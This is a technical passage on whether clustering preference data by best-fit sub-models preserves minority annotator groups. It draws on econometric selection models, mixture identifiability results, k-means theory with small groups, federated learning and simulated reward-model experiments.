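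A later dispute bears more directly on preferences. *A Test of Dual Labor Market Theory* (Dickens and Lang, 1985) fitted two wage equations to data that did not record which labor market each worker belonged to. Wages rose with schooling and experience in one equation and were nearly flat in the other. Two equations fitted much better than one. Critics, among them Heckman and Hotz in 1986, objected that a second equation could improve the fit just as much if all workers followed one wage equation but the model assumed the wrong error distribution. Two bell curves fit a lopsided distribution better than one does, even when the data come from a single population. Similarly, a second sub-model may improve the fit to preference data because the Bradley–Terry model describes a single group's choices poorly, rather than because a second group exists.

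### What happens if a developer adds a Mills term anyway

We can test Heckman's formula on the two bell curves from the previous section, which have true centers at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The hard cut put the blunt group's center at 1.17. Suppose the developer treats the measurements above the cut as the surviving part of one bell curve with center μ. Selection depends on the measurement itself, so ρ equals 1, and the formula gives an expected average of μ + λ(μ). Setting this equal to 1.17 gives μ = 0.80.

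The correction turns an estimate that was too high into one that is 20% too low. It accounts for the blunt members who fell below the cut but not for the gentle members who landed above it. If there were no separate groups, the same formula would correctly give μ = 0, so the Mills term works for a single population cut in half but not when there really are two groups.

Leaving the data in one pool avoids the problem. The pooled measurements have variance 1 + μ², which here is 2. A developer who knows that the noise variance is 1 can attribute the rest to the distance between the groups and recover μ = 1.

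A second obstacle is the lack of an instrument. In the wage example, children or other household circumstances can move a woman into or out of work without changing her wage offer. Sorting by fit has no such outside variation, because the assignment is calculated from the annotator's choices. A developer could introduce some by randomly varying how many comparisons each annotator makes. When the rule includes group size, that number affects where people with the same preferences are assigned. But the resulting term would still describe only people missing from one group, and each cluster also contains people from the other group.

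Reweighting fails for a more basic reason. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) proves that suitable weights completely remove selection bias provided that every possible data point, including its label, has some chance of entering the sample. Hard assignment of single comparisons breaks this condition because A-choices can never be assigned to the gentle sub-model. Reweighting the B-choices there therefore cannot recover how often the gentle camp chose A.

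### Where Heckman's model does fit

Some preference data do go missing the way wages do. An annotator may skip a prompt because both responses are offensive, or leave the project after a few unpleasant sessions. A quality filter may delete comparisons that look careless. If the people who skip, leave or fail the filter would have chosen differently from others with the same recorded characteristics, the remaining data are selected on unobservables before any sorting begins.

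Heckman's method can then help, if the developer has kept a record of what the missing annotators were shown. Its first step estimates who answers and who doesn't, which is impossible from a file that lists only completed comparisons. The developer also needs an instrument, and Howe suggests looking at which site, annotator or batch produced the data, or at random elements in the rule for collecting them. For skipped questions, one candidate is a bonus for answering, offered on randomly chosen prompts. A prompt's position in the session is a more doubtful candidate, because a tired annotator may skip more often and also choose differently.

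The formula above applies directly to ratings on a continuous scale. Choices between two responses need a version for binary outcomes, because adding λ to a score inside the logistic function does not remove the bias exactly. Such a correction only compensates for the missing answers, so the developer still has to find out which groups they came from.

### What single comparisons cannot reveal

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison per person may not be enough to find hidden groups, even with infinitely many people. Suppose that for half the population response A scores d points higher than B, and for the other half it scores d points lower. The share choosing A is

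P(A over B) = ½σ(d) + ½σ(−d)

= ½σ(d) + ½[1 − σ(d)]

= ½ = σ(0).

This is also the share in a population where nobody has any preference. The result holds for every value of d, so if the two halves disagree in this way about every pair of responses, extra prompts also do not help distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one.

The same algebra covers unequal groups. In the 90/10 example, if the minority's scores are the reverse of the majority's on every prompt, the share choosing A is

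0.9σ(d) + 0.1σ(−d) = 0.8σ(d) + 0.1.

A population with an 80% blunt camp and 20% who are indifferent gives the same choice probability, 0.8σ(d) + 0.2 × ½. On the prompt where the blunt camp chooses A 80% of the time, both populations choose it 74% of the time, even though a tenth of the people in the first population want gentler feedback and nobody in the second does.

Real groups are rarely exact opposites, since both presumably dislike gibberish, and this matters a great deal in theory. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two Bradley–Terry groups are generically identifiable from single comparisons among at least five items. "Generically" means that exceptions exist, including exact opposites, but make up a vanishing fraction of all possible combinations of scores and group sizes.

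Counting equations and unknowns suggests why five responses are needed. Five responses form ten pairs, each with an observable choice rate. The nine unknowns are four relative scores for each of the two groups and the size of one group. Four responses give only six rates for seven unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues needed algebraic geometry and a computer algebra program to show that there almost always is one.

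Their theorem assumes that the choice rates are known exactly, and it doesn't address sampling error or how hard the computation is. It also assumes that the same items appear in many comparisons, whereas a preference dataset may contain only a handful of judgments of any particular pair. Nearly opposite groups are identifiable in principle, but they produce almost the same data as populations without them.

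The theorem also depends on each group following the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In a single Bradley–Terry population, if 80% choose A over B and 80% choose B over C, then 94% must choose A over C. A mixture of groups generally deviates from this pattern, and the size of the deviations reveals the groups. But inconsistent preferences within one group also cause deviations. Critics raised the same objection to Dickens and Lang, and single comparisons offer little protection against this problem.

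### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues recommend a simple change to the question: show each person three responses and ask for the best one. Their result restates a theorem from econometrics that Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*. It represents a person's tastes by weights β on known features of a response, such as relevance or style, and a response's score is the weighted sum of its features. With one such choice per person and infinitely many people, the whole distribution of β in the population is identifiable under these conditions:

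- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- The features vary freely in every direction around zero.
- A person's tastes are independent of the prompts and responses that the person receives.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough that the distribution's moments determine it, as they do for a normal distribution.

An example shows where the information comes from. Take a blunt reply, a gentle one, and a third whose features lie exactly halfway between them. Suppose the blunt camp still prefers the blunt reply to the gentle one by four to one. Its choices are then 57% blunt, 29% halfway and 14% gentle, and the gentle camp's are the reverse. If the camps are equal in size, the overall shares are 36%, 29% and 36%, whereas an indifferent population would choose each reply a third of the time. The halfway reply gets a smaller share in the divided population because it is few people's favorite.

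This inference relies on scores being weighted sums of features. If they are not, it could instead be that everybody finds the halfway reply slightly worse than the other two, perhaps because it is vague. A neural reward model can easily represent that preference. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the case where rewards are not linear in known features, so their theorem does not cover most reward models in use.

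Identifiable groups can also take a lot of data to find. With three such replies, the 90/10 population chooses the halfway one 28.6% of the time, and the population of 80% blunt and 20% indifferent people chooses it 29.5% of the time. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 9,000 choices.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people, each with one of three personalities. The responses were short phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. Personalities 1 and 2 had exactly opposite tastes and each made up 30% of the population, and personality 3 made up the other 40%. Each simulated person made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The researchers trained several copies of a language model with soft assignment and, for each personality, reported the accuracy of the copy that served it best:

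| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Soft assignment, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Soft assignment, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models trained with the true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two phrases, soft assignment did little better than chance for the opposing personalities, as the theory predicts. With three phrases, their accuracy rose by about 7 and 3 points but was still about 18 points below the accuracy reached with the true labels. Accuracy for personality 3 fell slightly.

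The gain may not come entirely from identifiability. Choosing one of three phrases rejects two, so it gives more information than choosing between two. A comparison method that grouped people by the text of their chosen phrases, without using likelihoods, also gained 1 to 2 points from the third phrase. If the accuracies come from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the study's settings, each has a standard error of about 3 points. The experiment supports the theory's prediction that a third option helps, but it is weak evidence of how much one would help with real annotators.

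### Longer rankings and more groups

Full rankings carry more information than a single best choice. They are usually modeled with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a choice of the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce groups is not identifiable if people rank 2k − 1 or fewer items. For two groups, four items are both necessary and sufficient.

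"Not identifiable" here means that some mixtures, but not necessarily all, can't be distinguished from another mixture. Zhao and colleagues also prove that with six or more items, far more groups are generically identifiable: two with six items, six with eight, and 24 with ten. Still, they warn against reading too much into fitted groups. An earlier study divided Irish voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. Neither of the favorable theorems covers that case, so a different set of blocs might fit the same votes equally well.

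In an example from *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two populations produce identical data if each person ranks only two or three of four responses. In the first population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Both populations are evenly split on A against B and on C against D. They differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer C to D, and no ranking of three responses can contain both pairs.

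A group is defined by preferences that tend to occur together in the same people. In a gentle camp, for example, the people who want gentle feedback on a novel also tend to want it on a poem. A developer can learn this only from records that link several preferences of one person, because a 10% share of gentle choices on each of many prompts doesn't show whether the same people made them.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated rankings of different lengths. With comparisons of two responses, its clustering accuracy was no better than random guessing when there were three or four groups. Longer rankings allowed it to recover the groups. Part of the failure may be due to the fact that a single comparison is weak evidence of who made it, even if the developer knows every group's preferences exactly, as the 90/10 example showed. Low clustering accuracy therefore doesn't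 prove that the groups' preferences are unrecoverable.

To address this, Li and colleagues propose lengthening the rankings without asking annotators for more. A language model writes extra responses, and the method ranks them all below the ones that people ranked. In a check with a trained ranking model, over 81% of the extra responses scored lower. Li and colleagues prove that this makes k groups identifiable if there are at least k extra responses and every group gives them distinct scores. But no annotator has judged those responses. If a minority would have preferred some of them, perhaps because they are plainer or less polished, the method records the opposite preference.

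### What repeated answers add

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, that single anonymous answers to one question reveal only the average preference. A 50% split may mean that everybody answers at random, that half the people firmly prefer each response, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forces them to pick one. Allowing people to abstain reveals the last possibility, and two independent answers from each person to the same question distinguish the first two.

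With A-choices coded as +1 and B-choices as −1, suppose a person's two answers to the same question are independent given their type. The covariance of the two answers across people then equals the variance of the types' average answers, which Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement. An equivalent test compares how often two different people give opposite answers with how often one person does so when asked twice. The first rate exceeds the second by exactly half the persistent disagreement.

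In the 90/10 example, two different people disagree 38.5% of the time, while one person's two answers differ 32% of the time. In a uniform population that chooses A 74% of the time, both figures would be 38.5%. If 80% of people were blunt and 20% indifferent, one person's answers would differ 35.6% of the time. Single comparisons could not distinguish these populations. About 700 people answering twice would be enough to distinguish the 90/10 population from the partly indifferent one at two standard errors, compared with the 9,000 three-way choices calculated above.

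Two answers per person show that people differ, but not how. Suppose half of a population chooses A 92% of the time and the other half 56% of the time. The average rate of choosing A is again 74%, and one person's two answers again differ 32% of the time, but nobody in this population prefers B. A third answer distinguishes the two populations, because 5.8% of people in the 90/10 population choose B all three times, compared with 4.3% in this one. For two groups and one question, three independent answers per person are enough to determine both groups' preferences and sizes.

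The weak point is the assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent, since people remember what they said and may repeat it to be consistent. That would make passing moods look like lasting preferences. Using different prompts meant to test the same taste avoids the problem, but the developer then has to assume that they do.

The number of comparisons needed from each person depends on what the developer wants to learn. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights β can be recovered from that person's comparisons alone if the comparisons vary along every feature, which requires at least as many comparisons as features. They consider that number impractically large for a realistic reward model. Finding groups takes fewer comparisons per person because people in the same group can share a sub-model. In the previous section's example, 10 to 20 comparisons on divisive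 prompts were enough to sort nearly everyone correctly.

Even estimating the population's average scores can require asking each person the same question more than once. Suppose 60% of people score A two points above B, and the other 40% score B four points above A. A wins 54% of single comparisons, although B's average score is 0.4 points higher. The logistic function flattens strong preferences, so the strength of the minority's preference has little effect on A's win rate. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how often each person must judge the same pair on the same task before a developer can rank language models by average score. The required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average score between two models. Simply averaging each person's estimated scores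 requires a number that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ².

Existing datasets often contain few comparisons per person. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. In the 90/10 example, sorting with so few comparisons per person put between a third and a half of the minority in the majority group.

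## Do small groups survive clustering?

Econometricians have studied small groups using panel data, which record the same people, firms or countries repeatedly, just as preference data with annotator identifiers can record several comparisons by one person. Most of the theory about sorting such units into groups assumes that every group grows in proportion to the sample. *K-Means Panel Data Clustering in the Presence of Small Groups* (Nishi, 2025) drops that assumption because published applications have found very uneven groups. One study of stock returns, for example, found a group of 2,616 units and another of 19.

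### Two members among 120

Nishi's simplest simulation has three groups. Each of a unit's outcomes is a weighted sum of two recorded variables plus noise, with weights that depend on the unit's group. K-means, the standard hard-assignment algorithm for numerical data, runs the usual loop on whole units, assigning each one to the group whose weights predict its outcomes with the smallest squared error.

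The samples contained N = 60, 90 or 120 units. Nishi set the size of one group to roughly N^α and varied α from 0.2 to 1, so the group ranged from two members to 40% of the sample. Nishi gave the algorithm the true number of groups and ran it from 1,000 random starting points.

With 10 observations per unit, the estimates for the smallest group were by far the worst when it had two members among 120 units. At α = 0.2 the group has two members whether N is 60 or 120, so the larger sample added units only to the other groups. Increasing the observations per unit to 20 reduced the error.

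Nishi also counted how often k-means classified every unit correctly. With 20 observations per unit, it did so in nearly every run, however small the group. With 10 observations, perfect classification became rarer as the number of units grew. Some of that decline occurs simply because there are more units to classify. If each unit has a 1% chance of being in the wrong group, all 60 are right 55% of the time and all 120 are right 30% of the time. Group size had little effect on this measure in the simplest model, but a large effect in a model where each group also had its own path over time, because the algorithm then has to estimate more about each group from the same few members.

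These groups are easier to tell apart than most preferences. One observation in the simplest simulation reduces sorting errors about as much as 1.8 comparisons do in the 90/10 example, so 10 observations correspond to roughly 16 to 18 comparisons. Few preference datasets have that many comparisons per person.

The theory supports this. For a group of N^α units out of N, with α below one half, Nishi's guarantee of correct sorting requires the number of observations per unit to grow faster than N^(1 − 2α). At α = 0.2, ten times as many units require at least four times as many observations of each. A developer who recruits more annotators without asking each for more comparisons therefore moves away from the conditions that guarantee a very small group is sorted correctly.

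### Choosing the number of groups

In practice nobody knows how many groups there are. A common approach is to fit several numbers of groups and choose the one with the lowest value of

average squared error + penalty for the number of parameters.

The penalty discourages groups that only fit noise, but it can also remove small real groups, because losing one barely raises the average error. In Nishi's simplest simulation, merging a group of 10 of the 120 units into the nearest group adds about 0.33 to the average squared error. With 10 observations per unit, keeping the group separate adds two weights, for which a widely used penalty from Bai and Ng (2002) adds 0.46. The criterion is therefore lower after the merger, although the group is real and quite distinct.

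The simulations match this arithmetic. With 10 observations per unit, Bai and Ng's penalty tended to give too few groups when the smallest group had 17 or fewer of the 120 units. With 20 observations per unit, that threshold fell to about 10. For a fixed number of observations per unit, the problem got worse as N increased.

A much weaker penalty, based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), selected too many groups instead. In the simplest model, it selected five, the most Nishi allowed, in every run with 90 or 120 units. Nishi proposes an intermediate penalty that selected about three groups on average, but does not prove that it finds the right number in large samples.

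The three penalties also disagreed about real data on the sales growth of 417 Japanese firms:

| Penalty | Groups chosen | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and Ng | 2 | 334, 83 |
| Nishi | 3 | 320, 94, 3 |
| BIC | 8 | 130, 92, 77, 40, 39, 21, 17, 1 |

The group of three consists of metal producers whose sales growth falls much more steeply as total assets rise than other firms' does. Nobody knows the true groups here, so these firms may be a distinct type or outliers. Allowing more groups did not preserve this one. The BIC solution has eight groups, none with three members, and the additional groups mostly came from splitting the large ones.

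The same difficulty arises when a developer uses average loss to choose the number of sub-models. In the 90/10 example, replacing a single model with two correct sub-models lowers the average log-loss per comparison by 0.073. If the minority made up 1% of annotators instead of 10%, the reduction would be only 0.008, though minority members would benefit even more from a sub-model for their group. A developer who adds a sub-model only when the average improves enough may never add one for them.

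### Why clusters come out similar in size

Even with the right number of clusters, k-means tends to produce clusters that are more equal in size than the true groups, as Xiong, Wu and Chen described in 2009. Kearns and colleagues proved the same bias for hard assignment by likelihood alone.

Suppose 95% of people have measurements that follow a bell curve centered at 0, and the other 5% follow one centered at 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. With two clusters, k-means splits the scale at about 0.34, putting 60% of people in the lower cluster and 40% in the upper one. Nearly everyone in the small group lands in the upper cluster, but they make up only one in eight of its members. K-means converges to this split even if it starts from the true centers. If the two groups were equal in size and the same distance apart, k-means would sort 93% of people correctly.

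Clustering also makes errors when some groups vary more than others. Rivero (2022), in *Unobserved Grouped Heteroskedasticity and Fixed Effects*, points out that an unusual member of a highly variable group can look closer to another group's average and be assigned to that group instead. Rivero's method accounts for each group's variance when measuring distance. In simulations it outperformed methods that ignore variance, but its guarantees require the groups to be more clearly separated.

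With preference data, a developer who clusters annotators by their average choices may therefore misplace members of an erratic group. Sorting by Bradley–Terry likelihood is less prone to this error, because a sub-model can represent erratic choices with smaller score gaps.

### Good averages and misplaced people

Sorting can give accurate group averages even when it puts some people in the wrong group. Much of the evidence concerns grouped fixed effects, a model that Bonhomme and Manresa introduced in 2015. It describes the outcome of unit i at time t as

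yᵢₜ = x′ᵢₜθ + α(gᵢ, t) + uᵢₜ.

The first term is the effect of recorded variables, such as a country's income on its level of democracy. The second is a path over time shared by all members of group gᵢ, and the third is noise. The analyst does not know the groups, so the algorithm estimates them together with the paths, again by sorting and refitting.

In simulations modeled on their democracy data, Bonhomme and Manresa estimated the groups' common parameters precisely despite substantial misclassification. Dzemski and Okui (2020), in *Convergence rate of estimators of clustered panel models with misclassification*, explain how this can happen, using a simpler model in which each group has a single average. In this model, some units are much noisier than others, and the noisy ones may never be sorted reliably. If there are few enough of them, the estimated averages in large samples are as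 precise as if the analyst had known every unit's group.

"Few enough" is a strict condition. The share of unreliable units has to shrink faster than 1/√(NT), where N is the number of units and T is the number of observations on each. For 1,000 annotators with 20 comparisons each, that benchmark is 0.7%, or seven people. Recruiting more annotators without collecting more comparisons from each lowers the benchmark but leaves the share of misassigned people unchanged, so the condition eventually fails. The theorem also assumes that every group keeps at least a fixed share of the population, which excludes the tiny groups in Nishi's study.

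Where the theorem applies, it is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know how democracy developed in a typical member of each group, but it does not help a country or an annotator placed in the wrong group. In the 90/10 example with 10 comparisons each, the minority's cluster has almost exactly the right average, but 3% of the minority are placed in the majority's cluster. If the developer uses these assignments to decide which assistant each person receives, that 3% will get the blunt one, however accurate the gentle sub-model is.

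A developer can at least measure this uncertainty. Dzemski and Okui (2018), in *Confidence Set for Group Membership*, construct a list of plausible groups for each unit that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method tests each group against the unit's record and drops those that are incompatible. If only one group remains, the unit's membership is statistically clear. They also construct lists that contain the true groups of all units at once with the chosen probability.

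In an analysis that sorted countries into four groups by their paths toward democracy, these joint lists separated only the two most extreme groups. Each of the other countries had a best-fitting group, but the data did not rule out a neighboring one. Three comparisons from an annotator will probably also identify a best-fitting group without ruling out a neighboring one.

### When hard assignment has the advantage

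Not all statisticians consider hard assignment inferior. Langevin defends it on the grounds that outliers bias ordinary EM when groups overlap. In a limited sample from two large groups, EM may reach its highest likelihood by fitting one group to a few extreme values and the other to everybody else. The extreme values came from the tails of the real groups, but they appear in the fitted model as a separate small group.

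With enough data this solution loses its advantage, because the tails fill in. But the more the groups overlap, the more data this takes, and with less than that amount the bias may not shrink as data are added. By the same argument, a small group that EM finds in preference data may not be a real minority.

Langevin's hard-assignment method needs a classifier whose share of mistakes falls to zero. One such classifier uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a unit lies from a group's center relative to the spread and correlation of that group's data. Its accuracy comes from having many variables for each unit, so merely adding units is not enough. Preference data meet the conditions only in part:

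| Condition | Preference data |
|---|---|
| The share of misassigned units falls toward zero | Plausible with long records on divisive prompts, but not with a few comparisons per person |
| Outcomes can take extreme values | A choice between two responses cannot, so the weakness in EM that motivates the method is less of a concern |
| The algorithm starts close to the true parameters | The developer does not know them |
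| The number of groups is known, and each keeps gaining members | The number is usually unknown, and a tiny group gains members slowly |

Langevin notes that the estimates for a group can converge arbitrarily slowly if its share is small enough. Like the first of Auffray's two rules, the objective also omits group size, so it may have the same bias toward clusters of similar size where groups overlap. The argument therefore supports hard assignment for annotators whose records leave little doubt about their group, but soft assignment would give nearly the same result for them.

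### Devices that choose the model with the lowest loss

Engineers use an almost identical loop in clustered federated learning. Federated learning trains a model on data held by many devices or institutions, called clients, without collecting the data in one place. According to *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025), the clustered version usually assumes that each client's data come from one of K unknown distributions. In the framework of Ghosh and colleagues (2020), a server sends K models to the clients, and each client picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data and helps train it. If the client is an annotator and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is hard assignment by likelihood alone.

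Some tests of such methods use uneven groups, but the imbalance can be mild. *One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025) divides 15 clients into groups of 3, 7 and 5 in its unbalanced setting, and 30 clients into groups of 7, 14 and 9. The smallest group is at least 20% of the clients, so success in these tests is little evidence that a group of 2% would survive clustering.

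Clients with very little data are a related problem. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025) groups clients by the distribution of their labels, which is hard to estimate from a few examples. It suggests giving clients with little data less weight during clustering and leaves a systematic test to future work. Lowering their weight would make the clusters more stable. But if members of a minority use a product less, and so supply less data, it would also reduce their influence on which clusters form, and a low enough weight would cause the minority to be ignored.

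Privacy can also conflict with the survival of small groups. Differential privacy adds noise during training to hide any one client's contribution. Each client has more influence in a small cluster, so hiding it takes more noise. *Differentially Private Federated Clustering with Random Rebalancing* (2025) avoids small clusters by moving randomly chosen model updates from large clusters into small ones until every cluster has at least B updates in each round. According to the paper, raising B reduces the noise but puts more clients in the wrong cluster. If B is 20 and a group has five members, 15 of the 20 updates that train its model come from outsiders. The group still has a model, but that model is likely to heavily distort the group's preferences.

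### Clustering people who label text

Studies of annotators come closest to preference data, though they usually concern labels such as "hateful" rather than choices between responses. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages. It clustered annotators by how often they agreed with one another and trained a model to predict each cluster's labels. Clustering was useful only for the 15 datasets with more annotators than labels per text. In 11 of these, a vote among cluster models scored higher than a vote among models of individual annotators.

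The gain does not show that minority views survived. Belay and colleagues combined the cluster models by majority vote and scored the result against the annotators' majority label, so a model that perfectly reproduced a dissenting cluster's labels would get no credit where that cluster disagreed with the majority. The clusters also had widely varying amounts of data. For Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the three clusters had 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 labeled texts. The gain may come largely from pooling labels from annotators who had each labeled too few texts to train a good model.

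In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) measured how well each model matched its own cluster. They used tweets that 348 English and 390 Spanish annotators had labeled as sexist or not, with about 57 tweets per person. They described each annotator by three numbers: how often the person chose "sexist", how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their labels were split between the two options. They then used k-means to cluster the annotators on these numbers.

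They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when people are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. For the Spanish annotators, the score was 0.465 with two clusters and 0.349 with three, so the standard choice would have been two. But one of those two clusters included people who labeled anywhere from 7% to 89% of the tweets they annotated as sexist. A model trained on that cluster would have had to represent nearly opposite views of what counts as sexism.

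Someone who labels 20% of tweets as sexist and someone who labels 80% have equally uneven labels, so they get the same value on the third measure. They may also agree with the majority equally often. Only the first measure distinguishes them, and the other two accounted for most of the variation, so the clustering merged them. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore chose three clusters, with average rates of 27%, 47% and 68%. They could spot the problem because they knew which difference they wanted to preserve. A developer with thousands of prompts and no single rate to inspect could easily miss a similar merger.

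Demographic information about the annotators would not have helped much with the clustering. In the English data, gender, age, ethnicity, education and country had no significant association with cluster membership. This is discouraging for methods like Langevin's, which can use recorded characteristics like these to improve the sorting.

The smallest English cluster had 49 people, or 14% of the annotators. Because each tweet had only six annotators, just 97 of the 342 test tweets had a clear majority label from this cluster, and that majority was often a single person.

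Training then distorted the views of clusters that had survived. After ordinary fine-tuning, the English models based on GPT-4.1 mini matched their clusters closely. The model for the most lenient cluster labeled 21.4% of tweets as sexist, against a target of 21.5%, and the model for the strictest labeled 64.6%, against 63.5%. Mohammadi and colleagues then applied DPO to tweets on which the clusters disagreed, using each cluster's majority label as the preferred answer. The rates moved to 1.5% and 95.3%. As with hard assignment of single comparisons, the training data contained no dissent from within a cluster that could limit how extreme its model became. Adding tweets on which all the clusters agreed brought the rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%.

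The damage barely showed in the combined prediction. In the Spanish version of the experiment, DPO drove the lenient model to 0% and the strict model to 99.7%, so neither was still judging individual tweets. Their votes canceled out, which left the decision to the middle model. The three models together scored 85.5 out of 100 against the annotators' majority label, slightly higher than the 84.6 before DPO.

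## What happened when reward models were trained on best-fit clusters?

The study of sexism labels clustered its annotators before training the models. Four other teams ran the full assignment loop on simulated people, using reward models or language models in the same role.

| Experiment | Simulated people | Group shares | Data per person | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 60 | 50%, 50% | Not reported | Hard |
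| *The Sign Estimator* | 4,000, drawn from 200 personas | No fixed groups | 5 comparisons | Hard |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 | No fixed groups | 50 or 100 good/bad labels | Hard, with a leak |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | 1,500 | 15%, 20%, 30%, 35% | 32 comparisons | Soft |

### Groups of equal and unequal size

Chakraborty and colleagues studied imbalance and clustering separately. To study imbalance, they ran the test described earlier, which trained a single reward model on two groups. GPT-4 played the users, with instructions to prefer either responses that an elementary school student could easily understand or responses that only a PhD student in the field could. The model's accuracy on each group depended on the ratio between them:

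| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy on the larger group | Accuracy on the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the smaller group's loss came at the first step, so a minority of one in three did nearly as badly as a minority of one in eleven. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and where the groups disagree, the larger group can usually determine that, whether it is two or ten times the size of the smaller one.

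The same team mixed 30 users from each group and ran hard assignment with two reward models. After the fourth round, every user was in the correct cluster. Two other pairs of instructions, concise versus detailed and friendly versus unfriendly, gave similar results. Hard assignment can therefore find the groups in the easy case, where there are two of equal size and they differ sharply.

The blunt and gentle camps are much easier to separate when they are equal in size. In the 90/10 example with five comparisons each, a small random scatter in the starting sub-models led to a "minority" sub-model that predicted B 55% of the time instead of 80%. With equal camps, the best single model predicts A half the time, and the same scatter gives starting predictions of 55% and 45%. One round of sorting then puts 94% of each camp in the right cluster. The refitted gentle sub-model predicts B 81% of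 the time, and further rounds change nothing.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran an experiment with unequal groups, using GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. The 80% majority preferred positive reviews, and the other 20% preferred short ones. The final model wrote short, positive reviews, while training on a single reward model produced positive but long ones. But the groups were easy to reconcile, since a review can be both positive and short and each group cared little about what the other wanted. The result is also not evidence that clustering can find a 20% minority, because the researchers describe a set of preference pairs for each group, not individual users, and do not say whether the algorithm inferred the groups or received them.

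Chidambaram and colleagues gave the algorithm unequal groups to find. They simulated people from four countries, drawing each person's answers from that country's results in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international polls. A simulated Mexican, for example, had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, a 13% chance of opposing it and a 3% chance of not answering. The researchers recorded each answer as the chosen response and a random alternative as the rejected one. They then trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small open language model, with soft assignment. For comparison, they again grouped people by the text of their chosen answers.

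| Training method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Soft assignment | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Clusters based on text | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| Separate models trained with the true labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Compared with a single model, soft assignment raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, by 2.9 points and lowered it for Indonesia, the next smallest, by 1.7. Both changes could be due to chance, because each accuracy again has a standard error of almost 3 points if it comes from 256 examples. Even the models trained with the true country labels gained at most 2.5 points over the single model, so clustering had little room to improve accuracy.

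These accuracies also don't show whether Britain got its own sub-model. The researchers scored each country with whichever sub-model worked best for it, so several countries could share one. The text-based method divided people from the four countries into only two clusters, yet its accuracies were within a point of soft assignment's.

The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen response's score exceeds the rejected one's, changed more. Soft assignment produced margins 13% to 37% larger than training with the true labels did. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had found real structure within the countries, but the soft-assignment models were no more accurate on average than the true-label models. The margins could instead be larger because overconfident sub-models exaggerate them when sorting their own training data. Repeated rounds of training may also have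 widened them.

### How many clusters?

*The Sign Estimator* tested hard assignment with two, three and five clusters on a more varied population. It used 200 personas, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a set of scores to each persona's estimates, then drew 4,000 users from the personas and simulated five choices for each user.

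The study's goal was to recover the population's average scores, which a single Bradley–Terry model generally gets wrong. The study proves that when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the model weights each person by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the person's chance of choosing the first response. Someone who is 95% sure of every choice would get a fifth of the weight of someone who is 60% sure. The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, trains one model to predict as many choices correctly as possible, regardless of how confident the predictions are. It recovers the average ranking if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.

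To compare this with clustering, the researchers averaged the sub-models from each run. The average of two clusters was closer to the true average than a single standard model was, but three and five clusters did worse than two. The researchers suggest that each cluster had too little data or that the loop stopped at a poor sorting. The weighting could also matter. In the study's text, each sub-model is weighted by its number of users, but in the printed algorithm all sub-models are weighted equally, which would give small clusters too much influence. The sign estimator did better than every version, without requiring knowledge of who made which comparison.

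This result is weak evidence about minorities, because an average can be right even when the clusters are wrong. For example, cutting a single bell curve in half creates two false groups, but their average is still exactly the true center. The personas were also hard to tell apart, since on a randomly chosen prompt, two personas' chances of choosing a given response differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Each user had five comparisons, and if every prompt separated two groups by that much (55% against 45%), halving the sorting errors would take about 138 more per person.

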